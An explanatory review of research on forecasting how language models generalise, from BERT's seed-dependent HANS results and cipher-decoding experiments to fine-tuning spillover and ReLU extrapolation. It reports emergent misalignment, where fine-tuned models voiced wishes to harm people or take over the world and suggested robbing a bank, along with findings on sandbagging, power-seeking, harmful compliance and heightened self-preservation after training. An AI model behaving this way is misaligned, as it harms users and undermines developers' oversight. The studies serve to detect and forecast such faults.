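BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

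On ordinary MNLI examples, the 100 models all had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. But on HANS sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all the HANS pairs on which lexical overlap gives the wrong label, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models as two groups. One group used grammatical structure and did relatively well on these pairs, while the other treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The paper cites a 2022 finding that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of parameter values with low training error). On this account, small chance differences in training determined which basin a model ended up in, and you could not tell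 which from its MNLI score.

Results on the other five HANS categories, including the pairs that expose the subsequence and constituent heuristics, were fairly consistent across the 100 models. The MNLI counts may help to explain why. The lexical overlap counts include all the subsequence cases, which HANS tests separately. Without them, lexical overlap is right on 884 MNLI pairs and wrong on 189, or 82% right, compared with about 95% for the other two heuristics. The models therefore varied most on the heuristic that was least accurate on the training data. With only three heuristics to compare, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that such counts might also be useful for forecasting how much repeated runs will differ.

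A careful reader of MNLI could have listed the rules a model might learn from it, but could not have predicted whether a particular copy of BERT would score 0% or 66% on examples that swap the subject and object. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore needs to run the shortcut tests again.

### Deriving difficulty from next-word prediction

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what habits this training should leave behind when people use the model for something else, such as decoding a message. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction.)

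Their argument begins with Bayes' rule. Given an input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input. The second measures how common the output is regardless of the input. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so if the shift is known, only one sentence could have produced a given coded message. The first factor is zero for every other sentence, so the second should make no difference.

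But a network trained on a finite amount of text can only approximate the first factor, so several sentences remain plausible, and the more common ones have an advantage. Suppose the correct decoding of a message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it". The model's approximation might make the coded message 20 times as probable under "code" as under "come". If "come" is 100 times as common as "code" in that sentence, "come" is still five times as probable overall. The model's behaviour can follow this pattern even if the model doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

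Three forecasts follow:

- **Output probability:** accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is a common piece of text.
- **Task probability:** accuracy should be higher on tasks that appear often in the training text, because the model has had more examples from which to learn the first factor.
- **Input probability:** common inputs should sometimes help too, but less reliably, because networks often handle new inputs well once they have learned a task.

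All three imply only that one version of a task will be harder than another. McCoy and colleagues state that they do not claim a model cannot do the harder version.

### The cipher experiments

To vary probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and even less probable versions by shuffling the words of those sentences. They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older language model. The table gives some of the results for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. "Rot-13" is the cipher with a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers.

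| What varied | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Output, decoding rot-13 | News sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Output, reversing a list of words | News sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Input, encoding into rot-13 | News sentence: 21% | Shuffled words: 11% |
| Task, decoding a cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Task, applying a formula | 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
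| Task, sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |

The cipher results are especially hard to explain by the difficulty of the task, because a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3. But Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and tutorials still repeat his example. In C4, a large collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and less than 3% on each of the other 22. The first formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the second has no special use.

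Reverse alphabetical order might be harder for any system, so the researchers also tested number sorting. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but mentions of ascending and descending order occur at similar rates. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, scoring 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order.

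The theory also predicts particular wrong answers. In one experiment, the researchers changed one word of a news sentence to a similar but unlikely word and encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10 letters instead of 13, GPT-4 almost always failed, and its answers included the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

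Some results fit the predictions less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. Input probability had inconsistent effects, and in two of the four counting experiments the models did slightly better on the rarer inputs.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two Gemini scored zero throughout. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though it too did best with a shift of 13.

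Five models from four companies showed the same tendency, whereas copies of BERT trained on one dataset had disagreed about swapped subjects and objects. The theory of next-word prediction applies more generally, but its predictions are vaguer. HANS came with a predicted label for every pair, while the theory mostly predicts the direction of a difference. A result of 51% against 40% would have fit the theory as well as 51% against 13%.

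### Models that reason before answering

GPT-4 had to answer without intermediate steps in those experiments. Letting a model write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) might remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Its accuracy averaged 32% across all shifts, whereas without the reasoning it was zero at most shifts. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same problem with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

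Probability still affected accuracy. On rot-13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 70 of 100 common words but only 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw". In 55 of those 70 correct cases, the letters it had written in its chain of thought did not spell the word. GPT-4 can easily recover a common word from wrong letters, but the same tendency can turn correct letters into a wrong answer when the string is nonsense.

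Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether GPT-4 would decode a word correctly. Its main inputs were the probability of the word, the frequency of the shift in C4 and the number of steps needed per letter. For a shift of k, the number of steps is the smaller of k and 26 − k, because you can count forwards or backwards through the alphabet. All three inputs had a significant effect. Accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, which requires the most steps but is also the most frequent. The fitted formula reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy, though not the exact curve.

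OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to produce long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning that rewards success on reasoning problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher task, o1 scored 92% on the most probable answers and 47% on the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 overall, but like GPT-4, it was less accurate when the correct answer was less probable.

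The effect of task frequency had almost disappeared in o1. Forming a word from the first letters of a list of words is a common task, while using the second letters is rare. GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores near the maximum can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the messages were less probable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens (the units of text a model produces) with second letters than with first letters, even though it got almost all of both right.

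McCoy and colleagues see both the improvement and the remaining trend as consistent with their approach, since o1's training probably combined next-word prediction with rewards for reasoning. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of old and new behaviour would fit. A stricter test would require forecasting how much a given amount of reasoning training should shrink the gap.

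Results from 2025 are more fragmentary. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, decoded a message in a shift cipher but failed to encode one with a shift of 3. Its chain of thought for the decoding contains repeated doubts about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". The theory would predict both observations, since encoded text is a highly improbable output. GPT-4 also encoded less accurately than it decoded. But the evidence for DeepSeek-R1's encoding failure appears to rest on a single query.

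*CipherBank* (2025) classified the errors of R1 and other models on a range of ciphers. On two of the harder ciphers, all the models often got names wrong. Names are difficult to guess from context, so these errors too could be an effect of output probability, although the paper attributes them to weak symbolic reasoning.

Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview and R1, so testers should not assume that the older models' error rates apply to current systems. If a newer model scores close to 100% on both versions of a task, comparing accuracies cannot show whether it still has the old tendency. A tester would then need harder examples, as with the lists of words beginning with "i", or a finer measure, such as the number of tokens used.

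### Counting examples in the pretraining data

Frequency in the training text is the simplest predictor from this work, and it works best for isolated facts. A model can't deduce a birthday from a name, so it has to learn the birthday in training. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in C4 and 23% of those mentioned least. They also cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which showed that language models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in the pretraining data.

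Frequent inputs are usually also simple, so a forecaster has to separate the two effects. When GPT-4 counted the words in lists of up to 100, its accuracy for each length had a rank correlation of 0.84 with that number's frequency in C4 and, in absolute value, 0.70 with its size. The researchers then took numbers at least twice as frequent as a near neighbour and compared them with numbers one or two higher or lower. Accuracy was much higher for the frequent numbers, although the average list length was the same in both groups.

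A forecast based on word frequency may be good for a large batch of rare words but poor for any one of them. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured how accurately a network trained on Wikipedia restored each of about 29,000 tokens that had been hidden or altered. Average accuracy rose with frequency when the researchers grouped tokens of similar frequency, but accuracy on individual tokens varied widely.

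The choice of what to count also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained very small language models on problems with a mix of true and false answers, then measured how often a model favoured the true answer over a false one. In one version, all the false answers followed a single coherent rule.

| True / false answers in training | True answer favoured |
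|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 47.2% |
| 40 / 60 | 27.8% |
| 30 / 70 | 14.7% |
| 20 / 80 | 9.6% |

In this version the models favoured whichever answer was more frequent. When the false answers were random instead, the models favoured the true answer in 79.5% of comparisons with half the training answers false, and in 59.9% even with nine in ten false. The paper warns against reading the 59.9% as a preference for truth, because random errors are spread over many different answers. Someone forecasting which error a model will make should therefore count how often each specific wrong answer occurs, since the total number of errors can be misleading.

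*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies small language models that compare two entities. At successive stages of training, it uses logistic regression to predict the model's answers from the entities' frequency, position and value, alone and in every combination. If frequency alone predicts the answers almost as well as all three together, the model may be relying on a shortcut at that stage. The study also trains models on text with more even frequencies to test whether changing the data changes the behaviour. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests how word frequency affects models' handling of grammar, using closely matched pairs of sentences with controlled word frequencies, and reports both robustness and fragility when words are rare.

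Outsiders can rarely count anything in a commercial model's training data, so they have to use a public collection such as C4 as a substitute. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) instead estimates a model's expectations from its answers. The researchers gave versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible cipher shifts (counting zero) had produced each one. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model itself. A tester could use such preferences to choose which ciphers to try, without knowing how often any of them occurred in training.

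## Predicting what fine-tuning will change outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model to change how it handles one kind of request sometimes changes its answers to unrelated requests too. Researchers call these untargeted changes spillover, and several groups have tried to forecast them. A fine-tuning dataset, unlike a large language model's pretraining data, is usually small enough to read, but reading it does not always reveal how it will change the model.

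### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. A "misaligned" model acts against what its developers and users want.

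The headline figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the team selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code with an educational purpose, did not have the effect. The change therefore depended on whether the code looked like an attempt to harm the user, not only on whether it was vulnerable.

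Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

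They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given text) before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This suggests that at least two generalisation rules fit the car data: giving bad advice about cars, and acting like a malicious character, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining. A question about money is a discriminating input for these rules, because only the second would lead to bad advice about money.

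Not every model learns the broader rule. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds, and compared their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds. Three others showed the effect with only one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families it tested, but these were also large models.

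Training time also affects the outcome. In the open models that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found that an average of 93% of the coding skill appeared before any significant misalignment. A forecast based only on the dataset therefore misses several factors, including training time and, as with the 100 copies of BERT, chance.

### Forecasting faults from the text of the dataset

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to test how well anyone can forecast such changes. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase a particular fault. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, including deception, power-seeking and excessive refusal.

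Ten of the datasets each contain one type of flaw in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. The flaws are subtle enough that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag the answers as unsafe. Six datasets contain verified questions and answers on harmless subjects. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and flawed examples make up 0% to 50% of the data.

A fault counts as having "emerged" if the increase passes two tests. The first is a paired Wilcoxon test, a standard check of whether the model became consistently more likely to choose the bad option across the 200 multiple-choice questions for that fault. This test is too sensitive on its own, since a rise of half a percentage point can pass it. The second test requires the increase to exceed a threshold of μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause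 in the same model. The researchers chose K for each model so that changes from harmless datasets would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time.

Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and K is 3. The floor is then 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1 percentage point. A consistent rise from 3% to 5% counts, but a rise from 3% to 3.8% is too small to count, however consistent it is.

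The benchmark tests forecasters on models and datasets that are both new to them. Chen and colleagues held out the five strongest models and nine of the datasets, and each of the 426 test questions pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to forecast how a stronger one will respond to new data. Six of the nine held-out datasets are versions of one conversation collection, UltraChat, so the new data are less varied than nine unrelated datasets would be.

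Their best forecaster uses four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model:

- **Base rate (α):** how often the fault emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence (γ):** how consistently the dataset would teach this particular fault. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and a second one reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
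- **Breadth (B):** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the faults.
- **Susceptibility (b):** how often the target model already picks the bad option.

A logistic regression combines them. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

The forecast is 12% if all four signals are average, and 27% if only the fault's base rate is one standard deviation above average. If the dataset's coherence and breadth are also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

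The regression cannot reliably separate the effects of coherence and breadth, because breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores and the two have a correlation of 0.97. The negative weight on coherence is therefore not good evidence that teaching a fault consistently makes it less likely to emerge. When Chen and colleagues refitted the formula without coherence, the forecasts were just as good.

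The table compares the forecasters' AUROC scores.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Leading models, shown how weaker models responded to the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate of the fault alone | 0.713 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting questions | 0.682 |
| Best model prompted directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
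| Target model forecasting its own change | 0.448 |

When prompted directly, none of the 17 leading models did as well as always predicting the fault's base rate. Given the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched the regression's ranking, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206 against the regression's 0.134. Models forecasting themselves did worse than guessing, but they were weaker than the other models in the comparison, so they may be poor forecasters in general.

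The overall AUROC of 0.801 combines the ability to predict which datasets and models will cause a given fault with the ability to predict which faults will emerge from a given dataset. For a given fault, the base rate is the same for every dataset and model, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, whereas the forecaster that reads the data scores about 0.80. For a given dataset, the base rate alone scores 0.824, and reading the data adds almost nothing to the combination of base rate and susceptibility. Reading the data therefore helps a developer choose between datasets, but a list of the faults that usually emerge is nearly enough for choosing what to test after training on a particular dataset.

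### Filtering the data

If a forecast can identify dangerous datasets, it might also help identify the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues gave a language model a mixture of harmless and flawed examples and asked it to remove the flawed ones. Some of the flawed examples showed sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model caught 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecast and 21% with it.

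They also filtered 1,000 real UltraChat examples, removing 244. On the multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose less in four models when they were fine-tuned on the filtered data than when they were fine-tuned on all of it, but the differences were mostly tiny. The rate of bad answers rose by 0.9 points instead of 2.1 for Qwen3.5-4B, and by 1.2 instead of 1.3 for GPT-4.1. Removing 244 random examples worked better for GPT-4.1, with a rise of only 0.7 points, but made Qwen3.5-4B worse.

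Since the multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for behaviour in conversation, the researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, one language model talks to the target for up to 30 turns, and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour was from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored an average of 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The 0.04 difference between the filtered and unfiltered results is too small to distinguish from zero. UltraChat contains little harmful material, so any benefit from filtering is hard to detect. In a version of the data with 10% sycophantic examples, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% for one model and 59% for another.

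### Measuring spillover between traits

The benchmark turns each change into a yes or no. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured its size and direction for 24 traits, including harmless ones such as cooperation, caring about animals and following strict moral rules. They raised each trait in turn and measured what happened to the other 23, using four ways of raising a trait:

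- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction given to the model before the conversation
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers which score highly on the trait

They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before its training as an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method on every model. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait under test. The researchers converted a rating s to logit((s + 0.5)/101), where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), to stretch out differences near the ends of the scale. A model's score on a trait is the average of these values over the test prompts, divided by their standard deviation. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

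S(A → B) = (score on B after raising A) − (score on B before).

If the standard deviation is 1.5, a rise in ratings from 10 to 30 gives a spillover of 0.88, but a rise from 50 to 70 gives 0.56. The typical spillover was about a quarter of the change in the trait the researchers were trying to raise.

They then tested several ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, and scored each by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the measured spillover across pairs of traits.

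| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Drift: average effect of raising other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| Model's forecast of its own change | 0.24 |
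| Symmetry: effect of B on A | 0.18 |

The best forecast of how fine-tuning will change a model comes from running the same experiment on other models. Two of the three models are versions of the same one, which probably made the forecast more accurate. All three also learned from the same example answers, and no answer displays only one trait. An answer written to show cooperation might also sound confident or flattering, and every model would learn those traits too.

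System prompts did nearly as well and require no training. Examples in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the version trained as an assistant, so they are an unreliable substitute.

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions for every trait but not the results. It predicted about equally well whether Hunter and colleagues told it to use its intuition or gave it one of several theories of generalisation. The self-forecasts were positively correlated with the outcome, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. But in both experiments, data from other fine-tuning runs were much more informative than the self-forecasts.

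### Drift and symmetry

The drift forecast ignores which trait the developer is trying to raise. To forecast how cooperation training will affect honesty, for example, it averages the changes in honesty after training on all the other traits. This does as well as forecasting with the system prompts, so much of the spillover must be a general effect of fine-tuning. Whatever trait the researchers were raising, Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient.

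These changes moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. One possible explanation is that any narrow fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning on neutral datasets moved the traits in broadly similar directions, but usually less far.

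If fine-tuning effects were symmetric, a developer could find which harmless traits might bring out a dangerous one, such as power-seeking, by training a model to seek power and noting which harmless traits changed. She could then expect training on those traits to affect power-seeking. This hardly works for supervised fine-tuning. Training on spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Symmetry was a much better predictor for GRPO, with a correlation of 0.56, so the developer would need a different forecasting method for each type of training.

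Training on harmless traits produced some of the largest effects. In all three models, training on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests (by an average of 0.84) and punitiveness (0.62), and training a model to claim sentience increased its concern for self-preservation (1.10). Based on human psychology, we would expect a more cooperative model to be more agreeable, but agreeableness fell by 0.52.

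Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Given how much Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied between seeds, some of the individual figures might change in a second run.

### How far one fault spreads to other subjects

The same trait can also spill over into new subjects, and this kind of spillover follows a more regular pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy.

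On the probit scale, the rates in the training subject and the new subject followed a straight line, as Miller and colleagues found for accuracy. For 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line.

Forecasts for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For models trained on unsafe sports advice and tested on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

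The slope for unsafe advice also depends on which layers the developer trains. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose that in both cases 16% of the home-repair advice is unsafe when 50% of the medical advice is. If the medical rate then rises to 84%, the home-repair rate should rise to about 36% when only the first three layers are trained and 26% when only the last three are.

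Unlike the forecasts made from data alone, this one requires the fine-tuned model's rate in the training subject, so a developer can't make it before training. It can replace some testing in other subjects.

### Forecasting from activations

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a way to use a model's internal activations before training. To build one for sycophancy, you collect sycophantic and ordinary answers, average the model's activations over each group and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Next, you feed the fine-tuning examples to the untrained model and project their average activation onto this direction:

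projection = h · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the average activation and v is the persona vector. A high projection forecasts that fine-tuning will make the model more sycophantic.

A projection is high only relative to a baseline, because some prompts bring out flattery from any model. A natural baseline is the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers have a projection of 3.6 and the model's own answers have 2.0, the data are more sycophantic than the model by 1.6, and the forecast is an increase in sycophancy. The measured text can come from any source. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), for example, runs replies from differently trained models through a single fixed model and projects its activations onto seven persona vectors.

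The method assumes that the direction exists before fine-tuning and still matters afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's pretraining could still change the finished assistant's behaviour, which supports this assumption. But there may be no single direction for misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the directions produced by insecure code and by bad medical advice overlap only partly.

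The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code by two methods. The model moved along the misalignment direction when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they updated all its parameters on the same data. A projection would give the same forecast for both methods because it depends only on the data and the model before fine-tuning.

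In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted a model's activations. The shifts all pointed in broadly similar directions because they shared a large component. Even after the researchers removed that component, the shifts for traits that should be opposites did not point in opposite directions.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that doesn't use trait vectors. Before fine-tuning the model, they average its activations over the fine-tuning examples. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and use its answers to predict how it will answer after fine-tuning. They tested the method on datasets that make a model favour a particular animal, place or politician, even though people and automated filters had removed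 any example that seemed related to that favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast had the right direction in three cases, but was far too low for Reagan and completely wrong for New York. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so a forecaster who had to choose the multiple in advance might do worse. Still, GPT-4o found nothing when it read the same datasets. Text-based forecasters like Chen and colleagues' would probably do poorly here too, because they depend on a reader noticing something wrong.

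### Choosing what to test

Which forecast a developer can use depends on what she has access to.

| Method | What it needs | Needs the target's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-signal forecaster | The dataset, results of earlier fine-tuning on other data, the untrained model's answers to test questions | No |
| Spillover on another model | The dataset, another model to fine-tune, a test for each trait | No |
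| Persona vectors | The dataset, example answers with and without each trait | Yes |

Someone fine-tuning a commercial model through its maker's website can use either of the first two methods but cannot compute a persona vector. All three methods require naming the traits in advance, so none would reveal a change that nobody had thought to measure.

Suppose a researcher plans to fine-tune an assistant on cooperative conversations and can test only six traits thoroughly. She could start with two traits that shift after almost any fine-tuning, such as caring about the user. To choose the next three, she could fine-tune a smaller model on the same conversations and pick the traits that change most. If her results resembled those of Hunter and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests and punitiveness would be near the top of the list, although few people would think to test a cooperative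 model for either. She should choose the last trait at random from the rest. A rank correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in the ranking unexplained, so some traits that change a lot will be missing from the top of the list.

Before training the real model, she should write down whether she expects each trait to increase or decrease. Her control is a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral data. If compliance with harmful requests rises equally in both copies, the cooperative conversations did not cause the increase. Training each copy with a few different seeds would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

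The format of the test prompts can also affect the results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on data containing insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt included a coding template. A tester should therefore ask each question twice, once on its own and once in a format that resembles the training conversations.

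## Predicting extrapolation from the architecture

A network's architecture limits what it can do on unfamiliar inputs, and researchers can work out some of these limits before training a model. The resulting predictions apply to every network with that architecture. Most concern inputs that exceed the training data in some measurable way, such as larger numbers or longer sequences.

### Straight lines outside the training range

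In a feedforward network, each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit therefore adds a bend to an otherwise straight function, and the number of bends is finite. If you keep moving the input in one direction, you eventually pass the last bend, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

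"Eventually" could be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it is usually close to the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always had an R² above 0.99. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks. Along any direction v,

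[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t grows,

where β is a constant slope for that direction. The difference between the two sides shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but the experiments gave the same result for ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1. If the network continues in a straight line from there, its output is 1 + 2(x − 1), which falls short of the true value by (x − 1)².

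| x | True value | Forecast output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

A test at 1.1 would probably miss the failure, so a tester should go out to 2 or 3. She should also try −2 and −3, because the network can have a different slope on each side.

The prediction of 5 at x = 3 is less certain than the prediction of a straight line, because the theorem guarantees a constant slope but not that it equals the slope at the edge of the training data. Three equally spaced points give a test that works for any slope. If the outputs at 2, 3 and 4 lie on a line, then f(4) − 2f(3) + f(2) is zero, whereas for x² it is 2. A network trained on y = 2x over the same range is a suitable control. A straight line is the correct extrapolation for that function, so if the control also fails at 3, something other than curvature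 caused the failure.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, a nonlinear function that is linear along every ray from the origin.

A network can extrapolate even a linear function wrongly if the training data leave out some directions. If the target is x₁ + x₂ and x₂ was always 1 in training, the data don't show how x₂ affects the target. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. They connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training images lack camels against other backgrounds. A tester can look for such gaps and choose test points in the missing directions.

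Predictions about extrapolation depend on the network's architecture. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes. Graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a graph, can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training if their architecture suits the task. The standard algorithm repeatedly adds distances and takes the minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear.

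### Reverting to the best constant guess

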